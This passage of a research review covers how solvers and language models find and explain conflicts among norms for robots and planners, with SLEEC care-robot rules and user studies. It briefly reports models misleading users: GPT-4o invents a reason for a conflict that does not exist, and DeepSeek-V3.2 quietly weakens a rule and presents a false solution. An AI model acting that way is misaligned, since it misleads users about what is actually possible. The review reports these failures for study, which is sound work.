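| The robot has 20. | Yes, for example with 40 | part of the conflict |
| The glasses cost 20. | Yes, if they are free | part of the conflict |
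| The watch costs 20. | Yes, if it is free | part of the conflict |

The program could then reply, "I couldn't buy both because they cost 20 each and I had only 20." Each "yes" in the table comes with a witness plan, so the owner can see from the plan with 40 to spend that another 20 would have been enough.

This would take four more calls to the planner. Kasenberg and colleagues' algorithms take time exponential in the number of norms, but a long list of norms wouldn't slow these calls, because they would involve only the owner's request. The main difficulty is that the planner works from a single known starting state, and leaving a fact open would require it to search from several. As a possible extension, Kasenberg and colleagues mention explaining how the starting state would have to differ.

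*Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues, 2020) defines types of failure and sentence templates for explaining why a robot's action failed. With a template like this, the robot could say that it can't afford the watch after buying the glasses. But it could have bought the watch first, so explaining why it can't buy both requires considering every possible plan.

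### Language models that phrase the conflict

In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) use a solver to find the conflict and a large language model to put it into words. One of their applications plans university degrees. It chooses subjects for six alternating autumn and spring semesters so that the student gains the skills for a particular job.

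One student's plan puts a subject called Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and the student asks why it isn't in semester 4. The system answers in five steps:

1. It turns the question into a constraint that puts the subject in semester 4.
2. It adds this to the rules of the degree, together with a requirement that the new plan must be at least as good as the old one.
3. A solver finds that these constraints conflict and returns an irreducible infeasible set, which is a minimal conflict among numerical constraints. Here it contains the student's request and eight rules.
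4. The system replaces each constraint with a sentence from a template and links any two constraints that share a variable. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the result a graph of reasons.
5. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the graph into a paragraph.

The conflict is about the order of the subjects. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory and available only in autumn. Before taking it, the student needs Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming, both of which are available only in spring and require Programming Fundamentals. If the student takes Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, the next spring is semester 6 and the next autumn would be semester 7, which doesn't exist. The conflict also includes the rule that a student can't take a subject twice, because otherwise the student could take Programming Fundamentals in semester 2 and again in semester 4.

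The graph in step 4 is always connected. If a minimal conflict split into two groups of constraints with no variable in common, each group would be satisfiable by itself, because the conflict is minimal. Combining the two solutions would satisfy every constraint, so there would be no conflict.

The solver's result also determines which kind of answer is correct. If the conflict includes the requirement that the new plan be as good as the old one, the student's alternative is allowed but worse. If the conflict doesn't include that requirement, the alternative breaks the degree's rules. If there is no conflict, the alternative is as good as the original plan.

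A language model working without a solver can explain a conflict that doesn't exist. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the plan and the data, but no conflict, and asked why Programming Fundamentals wasn't in semester 3. It answered that placing it there would violate the prerequisites of later subjects, but a plan with the subject in semester 3 is equally good. GPT-4o had accepted the question's false premise and made up a reason for it, while the solver correctly found no conflict.

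They then tested whether the model gives better explanations with the graph than with a plain list of the same sentences. They used 130 questions, half about degrees and half about scheduling projects. With the graph, the explanations included 84 per cent of the reasons in the degree questions and 85 per cent in the project questions, compared with 64 and 69 per cent with the list. The graph made little difference for conflicts with fewer than five reasons, which the model could explain completely from the list. Lera-Leri and colleagues chose GPT-4o in March 2025, and the graph may help newer models less.

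Even 84 per cent is a problem, because an explanation that leaves out one member of a minimal conflict describes rules that a student could follow together. The score also measures only whether the text mentions each reason, so an explanation could mention all of them and still connect them wrongly.

A full score doesn't guarantee a full explanation either. For the question about semester 4, the text based on the graph covers all eight rules but leaves out the degree's six-semester limit. That limit is built into the variables, so it isn't on the list of constraints. The text based on the plain list covers only three of the rules but does mention the limit.

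The system relies on an expert to formalise the problem by writing the translation from questions into constraints and a sentence describing each type of constraint. If one of those sentences is wrong, the solver will still find a real conflict, but the language model will describe it fluently and incorrectly. Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to ask students whether the explanations are useful but haven't done so yet.

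### Language models that write the rules

A language model can also translate the user's problem into formal rules. When the solver finds no solution, the problem may be impossible, or the model may have mistranslated it. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, asks the model that wrote the translation which is the case.

The model writes an answer set program, with the data in one part and the constraints in another. If a solver finds no solution, Sarkar's system runs deletion on the constraints and sends the minimal core back to the model, with a message telling it to correct or remove any constraint that misrepresents the problem, or to leave them all unchanged if the problem is truly impossible. The system repeats this up to three times.

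One task was to draw up a roster for six workers over five days. The model's translation had no solution, and the core contained seven constraints: the staffing requirement for the last day and a shift limit for each of the six workers. The model had made the staffing requirement stricter than it was in the text. It corrected that constraint, and the solver found a valid roster.

Another task was to colour four points with three colours so that no two connected points match. This is impossible because every point is connected to every other. When the model DeepSeek-V3.2 was told only that no solution existed, it weakened the colouring rule and presented a colouring in which two connected points matched. When it was given the core, which consisted of the colouring rule alone, it kept the rule, and the system correctly reported that the problem was impossible.

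Sarkar tested the method on 77 problems, 14 of them impossible. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced false solutions to 11 of the 14 when given only the solver's error message, and to one when given the core. The same model produced no false solutions when asked to answer directly, without a solver, so adding a solver made it less reliable until the feedback improved.

The other model, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, produced no false solutions with either kind of feedback. It handled 69 of the 77 problems correctly with the core and 68 with the error message, so the core made almost no difference. The model got 76 right when it reasoned step by step without a solver.

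DeepSeek's improvement may have come largely from the wording of the feedback, though Sarkar credits the core. Only the feedback with the core included the option of leaving the constraints unchanged if the problem was impossible. In the colouring example, the core contained just one rule, so it can't have narrowed the search much. A third version, with that option but no core, would show whether the wording was responsible.

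Gemma's first translations were right for every problem in six of the seven categories, including seating and timetabling, but wrong for all 12 duty scheduling problems, which require counting how many people work each day and how many shifts each person has. Gemma corrected four of these after receiving feedback that included the core. This weakness matters for norms because rules about minimum staffing or maximum hours are common in workplaces.

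The method also can't detect a rule that the model leaves out. A missing rule makes the problem easier, so the solver finds a solution and returns no core. If the model omitted the ban on shoplifting, the shopping robot's money conflict would disappear, and the robot would have a plan that includes theft.

Showing the core to the person who wrote the rules adds a check that doesn't depend on the model that translated them. Suppose that model translates the ban on shoplifting as ¬leftStore U bought, which wrongly requires the purchase. The owner would read that the robot can't both refrain from stealing and leave the emergency money alone, but could see that it can do both by walking out with nothing. If a person can think of a possible plan that keeps every rule in the core as they meant it, the formal rules don't match what they meant, or the facts in the planning model are wrong.

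## Case studies of rules written by ethicists, lawyers and engineers

The people best placed to say what a care robot's rules should mean often work outside programming, in fields such as ethics, law or psychology, and each may think mainly of the rules from their own field. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe how such a group can write rules together. The group starts with broad principles, such as dignity and autonomy, and works out what each one requires of a particular robot. It then looks for conflicts among the resulting rules and adds exceptions. Townsend and colleagues call the norms social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC). They don't expect the process to settle every disagreement, and they accept that people may have to live with some deep moral conflicts.

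### When, then, unless

Their main example is a robot that helps people get dressed. In the SLEEC language, with a deadline added, its rule about the curtain is:

when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed

The request and the opening are events, which happen at a single moment. "underDressed" is a measure, which the robot can check at any time. The "unless" part, called a defeater, cancels the response and can replace it with another. A rule can also include an "otherwise" part, which gives the robot something else to do if it misses the first deadline. A response without a time limit must happen at the same moment as its trigger.

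A rule can have several defeaters. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a second one for the curtain rule, under which the robot opens the curtain after all if the user is highly distressed. In the SLEEC language, the last defeater that applies takes precedence, so distress has priority over modesty, and modesty over the request. Failure is still monotone because the exceptions are inside the rules.

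### Conflicts that need a trigger

As in the curtain game, a plain satisfiability test would miss these conflicts, because a robot keeps every rule of this kind if nothing ever triggers one. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* instead examines one rule at a time and asks what happens when something triggers it. It defines two kinds of conflict:

- A rule is vacuously conflicting if no trace that satisfies all the rules ever triggers it.
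- A rule is situationally conflicting if there is a situation that triggers it, in which the robot hasn't yet broken any rule, but from which every continuation breaks one.

A situation is a complete record of events and measures up to the trigger. It can also fix later values of some measures, for example that the user stays undressed for the next hour. A rule is vacuously conflicting exactly when every situation that triggers it leads to a conflict.

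Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give an abstract example of a vacuous conflict. Applied to a care robot, it could look like this:

1. When the user falls, call a nurse within 5 minutes.
2. When calling a nurse, unlock the door within 5 minutes.
3. When the user falls, do not unlock the door for 10 minutes.

After a fall, the robot must call the nurse by minute 5 and therefore unlock the door by minute 10, which rule 3 forbids. If the fall is treated as a background fact, the three rules form a minimal conflict. Any two of them are compatible, so a program that compares rules in pairs would miss the conflict. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways of checking SLEEC rules, one that compares them in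 pairs and one that considers the whole set.

### Forced and blocked obligations

Two made-up rules from the 2024 study show how a situational conflict arises:

- A: When someone calls support, open the curtain within 40 minutes.
- B: When a dressed user asks for an open curtain, do not open it for 30 minutes.

Someone calls support at minute 1, so the robot has until minute 41 to open the curtain. At minute 11 the curtain is still shut, and the user, who is dressed, asks the robot to open it. Rule B now forbids this from minute 11 through minute 41, so the robot can't meet the deadline without breaking the rule. If the user had asked at minute 10, the ban would have ended at minute 40, and the robot could have opened the curtain at minute 41.

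The study's program, LEGOS-SLEEC, finds such situations by keeping track of obligations. An obligation is active from its trigger until the robot fulfils or violates it. An active obligation is forced if the robot has no alternative to it, either because the rule has no "otherwise" part or because something blocks every alternative listed there. An obligation is blocked if a forced one rules it out. An obligation to act is blocked when a forced ban on the same action lasts at least until the deadline, as it does here:

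1 + 40 ≤ 11 + 30

Both obligations are forced, so the robot cannot meet one without violating the other. If rule A instead ended with "otherwise send a message", the robot could miss the first deadline and send the message without breaking rule A. Opening the curtain would no longer be forced, so there would be no conflict.

A robot in a situational conflict may have been able to avoid it. This robot could have opened the curtain in the first ten minutes, just as Hamblin's soldier could have avoided his by not making a promise. A situational conflict is therefore weaker evidence of a faulty rulebook than an unrealizable core is. But rule A gives the robot no reason to hurry, so the designer still needs to know about the risk.

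### From a situation to a diagnosis

Once the program finds a situation, it adds the situation to the background facts and has a solver prove that no trace satisfies all the rules. The diagnosis shows the situation, the rule whose response is blocked, and the rules that block it. It also highlights the clauses that the proof used.

In one diagnosis, a deaf patient falls just as someone calls support. One rule requires the robot to keep a fallen patient company unless the patient can hear. Another forbids this when someone calls support. The situation makes clear that the rules clash only for deaf patients, so it supplements the list of rules much as a counterstrategy supplements an unrealizable core. The first version also listed every other measure, such as whether the patient was dressed. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report in *LEGOS-SLEEC* that users found this excessive.

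### Conflicts in nine systems

The 2024 study applied the program to 233 rules for nine real systems, some still being designed and at least one already in use. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules. Each system had one or two technical authors and one to four others. They reviewed the rules by hand before anyone ran the program.

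| System | Purpose | Rules | Defeaters | Situational conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | helps elderly and disabled people at home | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| ASPEN | diagnoses and treats tree diseases | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| AutoCar | makes way for emergency vehicles | 19 | 20 | 4 |
| BSN | monitors patients through body sensors | 29 | 4 | 0 |
| DressAssist | helps people get dressed | 31 | 39 | 1 |
| CSI-Cobot | keeps factory robots safe | 20 | 8 | 0 |
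| DAISY | guides patients through emergency triage | 26 | 20 | 1 |
| DPA | checks agreements against data protection law | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| SafeSCAD | monitors drivers' attention | 28 | 3 | 8 |

The program found no vacuous conflicts and 20 situational ones, and the people who wrote the rules judged all 20 to be genuine. Each involved two or three rules. The analysis took less than a minute per system on a laptop.

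The program also looked for other problems, such as redundant rules and harmful behaviour that the rules allowed. The reported totals for all problems are unreliable. The study's abstract gives 62, its results table adds up to 68, and Kolyakov and colleagues give 40 for the same number of rules. The figure of 20 situational conflicts is more reliable because it appears in both the study's text and its table.

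Nine systems are too few to tell whether defeaters reduce conflicts. DressAssist has more defeaters than rules and only one conflict, while SafeSCAD has three defeaters and eight conflicts. Perhaps the defeaters had already settled many clashes, but AutoCar has four conflicts despite its 20 defeaters.

Each conflict depended on only two or three of a system's 20 to 33 measures, which makes the diagnosis easier to read because most measures are irrelevant. According to *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, the small number also means that the rules conflict only in highly limited circumstances. That doesn't follow, because a conflict that depends on two measures can arise whatever the values of the others. For example, a conflict that requires only that the user is awake and dressed could arise every day.

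### Conflicts that the checks missed

Short conflicts are also the kind that this method is best at finding, because it looks for a response that obligations already in force rule out. It can miss a conflict that depends on obligations still to come. The study gives an abstract example with four rules, which could belong to a cleaning robot:

1. When the user asks for a drink, bring it within 5 minutes.
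2. When starting to vacuum a room, bring no drinks for 4 minutes.
3. When the user names another room, start vacuuming it within 3 minutes.
4. When the user asks for a drink, do not start vacuuming a room for 1 minute.

Suppose the robot starts vacuuming a room at minute 0, and at minute 1 the user asks for a drink and names another room. The drink is due by minute 6. The current ban on drinks ends at minute 4, but the robot has to start on the other room after minute 2 and no later than minute 4, which extends the ban past minute 6. The program would report that rules 1 and 2 can clash when the robot starts a room while the user is waiting for a drink, but not that the clash is already unavoidable at minute 1.

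The study attributes the absence of vacuous conflicts to the careful manual review. But the program also treated every event and measure as independent of the others. Feng and colleagues describe two rules for a low battery, one to mute notifications and one to send the user a warning. The robot can't do both at once, but a program without information about the two events detects no conflict.

They asked GPT-4 to suggest such relationships for the same nine systems. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist checked the 103 suggestions and accepted 53. Of these, 27 were pairs of events that exclude each other. With the accepted relationships added as background facts, the program found six vacuous conflicts, five in DAISY and one in ASPEN. The program had found none earlier partly because it lacked these facts.

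The battery conflict, at least, is easy to fix. It arises because neither response has a time limit, so both must happen at once. If the robot had a minute to mute its notifications, it could send the warning first.

Another test by Feng and colleagues suggests that people miss many conflicts when they review a long list of rules by hand. A lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for Casper, a robot that helps people with dementia, and checked them by hand. A program then found 22 vacuous conflicts and two situational ones. The definitions apply to individual rules, so a clash between two rules can count twice. The 22 vacuous conflicts could therefore be as few as 11 separate clashes, which would still be a lot. A philosopher and a psychologist wrote 19 rules for a health-monitoring app, and the program found no conflicts among them.

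In both studies, co-authors wrote the rules and judged the results. The teams kept these co-authors separate from those who developed the methods, but outsiders might have been more critical. The 2024 study also had no comparison group that worked without the diagnoses.

### How the authors repaired their rules

Across all the kinds of problem in the 2024 study, 60 per cent of the changes to rules were additions, 23 per cent were refinements, 10 per cent were deletions and 7 per cent were mergers. Additions were common partly because the rules had often failed to prevent some harmful behaviour. For situational conflicts, the authors mainly merged and refined rules or changed definitions. Giving up a whole norm, which is the repair a correction set describes, was therefore rare in practice. The authors also wanted the program to suggest repairs, but it didn't.

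Calinescu and colleagues show what such a refinement can look like, using two rules for the ALMI robot:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

If the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, the robot must not call until after minute 4. If the smoke alarm then sounds at minute 1, the robot must call by minute 3. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to 1 minute, so that it always ends before a call about a later alarm is due.

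This works when the fall comes first. But suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0 and the robot still hasn't called at minute 1, when the user falls and refuses help. The robot must call by minute 2, but the new ban also lasts until minute 2, so the repaired rules still have a situational conflict by the 2024 definition. Calinescu and colleagues say that a smoke alarm overrides the ban in the robot's control software, which would settle this case too. Adding "unless there is smoke" to the ban would state the same priority in the rules, where their authors could see it.

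The whole-set check also revealed that the second rule stops the robot from calling for help when it is most needed, because an unconscious person can't assent. The rules conflict with the robot's purpose here, not with each other. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limit the ban to responsive users. The robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the user responds.

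### Tracing a conflict to the values behind it

A group can fix a clash between two rules without discussing which value should give way. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make that choice explicit. The group first records the system's goals and the values behind them, then breaks the goals down into tasks, which a program translates into SLEEC rules. When two rules clash, people can trace them back to the goals and values they serve.

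Their case study is BSN, the patient-monitoring system. In one example, a patient at high risk asks the system to stop monitoring and doesn't consent to it alerting anyone. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver to protect the patient from harm, while another forbids this to protect the patient's autonomy and privacy.

The 2024 study had found no situational conflicts among its 29 rules for BSN. The rules that Silva Junior and colleagues generated from goals did contain one, between these two:

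- When outdoor tracking starts up, begin tracking within 300 seconds.
- When a change to partial consent takes effect, do not track outdoors.

The first rule serves the goal of monitoring the patient's vital signs, and the second that of adjusting the system to the patient's consent, which the group had linked to autonomy. Silva Junior and colleagues say the rules conflict when a patient changes their consent during outdoor tracking.

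The printed rules don't quite express this. The second rule has no time limit, so under the 2024 definitions it forbids tracking only at the moment the new consent takes effect. It conflicts with the first rule only if that moment comes at the very end of the 300 seconds and tracking hasn't yet begun. If a patient withdrew consent halfway through a walk, the system could continue tracking a second later without breaking either rule. The program therefore found a much narrower conflict than the one people later discussed.

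Two experts in writing requirements and the engineer responsible for BSN met to resolve the conflict. Silva Junior and colleagues treat safety as non-negotiable but allow trade-offs over autonomy and privacy. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the rule against outdoor tracking.

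This ends the conflict, but the rule they removed was the one that protected the patient's choice, and no patient took part in the meeting. The consent goal was to monitor only the vital signs that the patient had authorised. Anonymising the data gives the patient some privacy, but the sensors still collect data the patient no longer wants collected. The record of goals shows this loss, whereas rechecking the rules would show only that the conflict is gone.

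The diagnosis also omitted the fact that decided the outcome, which was that the sensors had to stay on. If the program had listed this fact as a member of the conflict, the group would have seen that it could also repair the conflict by redesigning the system so that patients can switch the sensors off.

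## Experiments on whether people understand the explanations

The experts who wrote the rules for those nine systems accepted every situational conflict as genuine, but no second group worked on the same rules without the diagnoses. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare people who see it with people who don't. They also have to decide what counts as help. For the shopping robot's owner, it could mean four things:

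- **Finding the clash:** the owner can tell which norms and facts conflict.
- **Repairing the rules:** the owner makes a change that lets the robot comply.
- **Believing the claim:** the owner is convinced that no plan keeps every norm.
- **Accepting the robot's conduct:** the owner thinks the robot was right to come home with nothing.

An explanation can achieve one of these without the others. An owner who puts 100 in the purse has repaired the money conflict but may not understand it. Another may understand the conflict but suspect the robot overlooked a discount. A third may believe the robot had to break a norm and still wish it had used the emergency money.

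People also differ in what they expect from an explanation. *Abstraction for Zooming-In to Unsolvability Reasons of Grid-Cell Problems* (2019) describes a study in which ten computer science PhD students were given grid puzzles with no solution and asked to mark the reason. In some puzzles, obstacles cut off part of the grid. The researchers expected the students to mark all the obstacles around the unreachable cells, but some marked a single obstacle whose removal would open a way in. That obstacle is a correction set, so these students identified a way to repair the puzzle rather than the reason it had no solution.

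### Choosing which goals to give up

The largest test of minimal conflicts comes from planning. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) compared people who could ask about conflicts with people who couldn't. The three tasks were organising a parent's afternoon, delivering packages with limited fuel, and collecting data with a Mars rover. Each task had 13 to 15 goals, which no plan could achieve together, and 25 to 102 minimal conflicts.

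Each goal was worth a fixed number of points. Participants chose some goals, and a planner either found a plan that achieved them or reported that none existed. They could then revise their choice for up to 30 minutes. Each person received £5 and a bonus of up to £2.50 that depended on their best score.

Half of the participants could also ask questions. If they asked why a plan left out a goal, the program listed what they would have to give up to achieve it. If their chosen goals had no plan, the program listed the minimal conflicts among them. The other half could learn about conflicts only by trying different combinations of goals, so comparing the two groups shows what the answers add to trial and error.

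There were 100 participants per task, 50 in each group. The results differed between tasks:

- In the parent's afternoon, the group with explanations scored significantly higher throughout.
- In the delivery task, the two groups began at a similar pace, but the group with explanations was significantly ahead from minute 15.
- In the rover task, the group with explanations took an early lead, but the other group caught up. The difference wasn't significant.

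Eifler and colleagues attribute the weaker rover result partly to inexperience, because people who had already done the other tasks did better with the explanations than newcomers did. But even among experienced participants, those with explanations did not do significantly better than those without. The rover task also had more conflicts between two goals than the other tasks. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier report on the project by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, notes that such conflicts are easy to spot and remember. People without explanations may therefore have found many of them by themselves.

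The way Eifler and colleagues selected participants may have exaggerated the benefit. They excluded people in the explanation group who never asked a question, but they couldn't identify equally passive people in the other group. A footnote gives a dropout rate of 25 per cent among first-time users. If people who ask nothing also try less hard, the explanation group would have scored higher even if the answers were useless.

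The score measures how well people repair a set of goals when they already know what each goal is worth, but a real owner may have to work out those values too. The score also doesn't measure whether participants could say which goals conflicted, or whether they believed that no plan existed when the planner found none.

Participants' comments suggest that a list of conflicting goals leaves some questions unanswered. Of the suggestions from people without explanations, 16 per cent were requests for the kind of information about conflicts that the other group had. Another 14 per cent were requests for information about how the simulated world worked, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. Whether trucks can do this is a background fact, so a minimal conflict made only of goals doesn't include it.

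### Menus and conversations

Fouilhé and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that information about conflicts helps, and they test whether people benefit more when they can get it through conversation. Their system uses several copies of a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, around a conventional program that finds the conflicts:

1. One copy suggests up to three questions, based on the user's current goals and earlier questions. Fouilhé and colleagues added it because people in a pilot study struggled to think of questions.
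2. Another copy works out what type of question the user is asking and which goals it concerns, and tells the user how it understood the question.
3. The conventional program computes the relevant minimal conflicts and correction sets.
4. A third copy puts the result into words. It may select or summarise conflicts if there are many, and it can answer follow-up questions.

A question about how to achieve something needs a different calculation from a question about why the plan doesn't achieve it. Let A be the norms that the user asks about and B all the norms that the current plan breaks. The program takes each minimal correction set that contains no member of A, removes the members of B, and keeps the smallest sets that remain:

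min { R ∖ B : R is a minimal correction set and R ∩ A = ∅ }

Suppose the shopping robot has walked straight out, breaking norms 1 and 5, and the owner asks how it could have brought the item home. The correction sets without norm 1 are {2, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}. Removing norm 5, which the plan already breaks, leaves {2, 4}, {2}, {3, 4} and {3}. The smallest are {2} and {3}, so the robot could have brought the item home by giving up norm 2 or norm 3.

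66 people used the conversational system, and 65 chose questions from a menu and got answers based on templates. They had 15 minutes to plan the family's afternoon, a task with 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal correction sets. The best plan was worth 27 of the 37 total points. It left out the parent's drink with friends, although no goal was worth more. The drink was from 15:00 to 17:00, but the parent was the only driver and had to take the children from the gymnasium to their music lessons between 16:00 and 17:00. Someone who began by choosing the most valuable goals, a common strategy in the 2022 experiment, would have had to drop the drink later to reach the best plan.

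The two groups did about equally well, with average scores of 20.8 for conversation and 20.5 for menus. Ten people in the conversation group and nine in the menu group found the best plan. People rated the conversational system as significantly more helpful. Since both groups had access to the same conflicts, the experiment compared the whole interfaces, including the suggested questions, and did not test the value of the conflicts themselves.

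In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, but the menu group showed no such link. That could mean the conversations helped, or that more motivated people both asked more questions and worked harder.

A high score is also weaker evidence of understanding in this experiment. Participants took 62 per cent of their questions from a list of suggestions, which often included whether any more goals could be added. The program could answer by naming goals that still fitted, so a participant could improve the plan without learning why the other goals didn't fit.

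Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the questions and found that the system had classified 91 correctly. They did not check whether its answers described the conflicts accurately. This is a concern because GPT-4o left out members of many conflicts in Lera-Leri and colleagues' tests. Participants couldn't check the answers against a plan either, because the interface showed only which goals each plan achieved.

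### Repairing written rules

In two small studies, researchers asked experts to correct conflicting rules in the SLEEC language. In the first, Kolyakov and colleagues gave a psychologist, a doctor, a software engineer and a philosopher two versions of LEGOS-SLEEC. Both versions showed the conflicting rules and a situation where they clash. The old version listed every measure in that situation, while the new one listed only those that the conflicting rules mention. This reduced the list from 15 measures to 3 for the care robot ALMI and from 21 to 3 for a system that monitors drivers.

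The table shows how long each person took to understand and resolve a conflict. The paper gives no unit, but the times are presumably in minutes:

| Person | ALMI | Driver monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 6.27 (old version) | 2.49 (new version) |
| Doctor | 1.50 (old version) | 1.15 (new version) |
| Software engineer | 2.42 (new version) | 3.51 (old version) |
| Philosopher | 2.36 (new version) | 3.39 (old version) |

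All four people were faster with the new version, but each person used the two versions on different cases. On the driver-monitoring case, both people who used the new version were faster than both who used the old one. But on ALMI, the doctor was faster with the old version than either person who used the new one. The doctor was also the fastest on the driver-monitoring case, so differences between people may matter as much as differences between versions.

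The new version also had an editor that completed the rules as people typed, and Kolyakov and colleagues acknowledge that this saved time. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of leaving out irrelevant measures. It also doesn't test the value of naming the conflicting rules, because both versions did that. Kolyakov and colleagues recorded how long the repairs took but not how good they were.

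Another part of the study gives some evidence that short lists help. When a set of rules failed to prevent some harm, the new version listed the rules that might be relevant. Participants found a list of three rules useful, but a list of nine less so, because reading it was much like reading the whole rulebook.

The second study, *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025), tested a program called SLEEC-LLM. When a conventional checker finds a conflict, it returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that leads to the conflict. For instance, one rule might require a robot to call for help within two minutes of a fall, while another forbids the call if the emergency is minor. The checker would return a fall, two readings of the emergency level and a series of clock ticks, which a lawyer would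 struggle to interpret. SLEEC-LLM gives the counterexample, the rules and a description of the system to a language model, which describes the conflict in ordinary language and suggests two repairs.

Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes per task to correct four errors that the researchers had put into a set of rules. One group worked on ALMI with the language model and then on ASPEN, a forest-monitoring drone, without it. The other group worked on ASPEN with the model and then on ALMI without it.

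| Task | Errors corrected | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI with the model | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| ASPEN with the model | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
| ALMI without the model | 2 of 4 | 25 minutes (time ran out) | 6 |
| ASPEN without the model | 2 of 4 | 25 minutes (time ran out) | 8 |

Kleijwegt and colleagues report that the model reduced both the average time and the average number of attempts per error by 63 per cent. The time figure is the total time divided by the number of errors corrected. The groups spent 37.5 minutes on eight errors with the model (4.7 minutes each) and 50 minutes on four errors without it (12.5 minutes each), so the total time fell by only a quarter.

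Both groups used the model on their first task. Practice should have made the second task easier, which would make the model look less useful than it was. But participants may also have been tired by then or come to rely on the model's suggestions. With only two groups, the study can't separate these effects.

Participants who corrected more errors did not necessarily understand them better, because they could adopt a suggested repair without working out why the rules clashed. The checker tests only whether the new rules are consistent, so it would also accept a repair like the one that removed the rule protecting the patient's choice in BSN, the patient-monitoring system. Participants said they felt more confident with the model, although some of its suggestions had incorrect syntax.

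The study compares raw counterexamples with a language model's account of them, so neither group received a minimal conflict from a solver. The model had to identify the conflicting rules itself, and its answer form had spaces for only two, so the robot's money conflict, which involves three norms, wouldn't fit.

### What people prefer to read

Other experiments asked people which explanation they preferred. In 2019, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Why Can’t You Do That HAL?*, presented a way to explain why a planning task has no solution by using simplified models instead of minimal conflicts:

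1. The program starts with versions of the task that leave out some facts and therefore have a solution. These represent what the user may believe.
2. It adds facts back until no solution remains, looking for the set of facts that is cheapest to explain.
3. It takes a slightly simpler version that still has a solution and finds milestones that every plan for it must reach.
4. It reports the added facts and the first milestone that the agent can no longer reach.

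In one example, a Mars rover has to collect a rock sample, but the mission controller doesn't know that the ground around the rock is too rough to cross. The explanation includes the missing fact about the terrain and the conclusion that the rover can't reach the rock.

To test such explanations, Sreedharan and colleagues showed people a conversation in which Alice asks Bob to send a package by plane. Bob can't, because the trucks don't have enough fuel to get it to the airport. Participants chose which explanation Bob should give. All the options mentioned the fuel but differed in what came next.

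In the first experiment, 39 people chose among three explanations Bob could give. He could state the milestone that couldn't be reached (getting the package to the airport), state it and add one example of a failed plan, or give only several failed plans. Of these people, 95 per cent chose one of the first two, which were shorter, and 51 per cent chose the milestone alone. The second experiment, with 60 valid responses, replaced the several failed plans with a single one. About 44 per cent wanted both the milestone and the failed plan, 31 per cent only the milestone, and 25 per cent only the failed plan.

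More than two thirds of the people in the second experiment chose an explanation that included a concrete plan. That gives some reason to expect that people would like witness plans, but a witness plan shows that a norm is necessary for the conflict, while a failed plan only shows one attempt going wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues also measured only preference. They didn't test whether any of the explanations helped participants understand the problem, and the participants weren't trying to send a package themselves.

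*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a study in which 130 people compared explanations about meeting schedules. Half compared explanations of length two and three, and the other half compared explanations of length two and four. Both groups clearly preferred the shorter ones, and the preference was stronger when the difference in length was larger. This is a reason to look for small conflicts, but people may also like an explanation that leaves out something they need.

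### Wording and trust

A program's wording can make the same content much easier or harder to follow. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, using the robot that can afford either the glasses or the watch. Their program translates temporal logic into ordinary English. For the ban on shoplifting, it moves the "not" to the front of the formula, turns the conditions into clauses with "while" and "which", and drops the word "eventually". This produces a sentence about not leaving the store with "any thing which I have not bought".

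They collected usable answers from 89 people online, who read five short dialogues and rated three statements on a five-point scale. The statements were about whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, whether they understood how it made decisions, and whether they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. The experiment compared three versions of the dialogues:

- The full version used the program's explanations and its English.
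- The literal version had the same content but translated the formulas almost word for word, with phrases such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".
- The vague version consisted of short sentences that the researchers had written by hand, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules". It didn't say which rules or describe the alternative.

People rated the full version significantly higher than either of the others for both kinds of understanding. They also trusted the robot more with the full version than with the literal one. The difference in trust between the full and vague versions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), although Kasenberg and colleagues say the study confirmed their hypothesis about trust.

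Only the comparison with the literal version isolates the effect of wording. The vague version differs in both wording and content, so comparing against it can't show which mattered. But the literal version is a weak baseline, because its sentences barely read as English.

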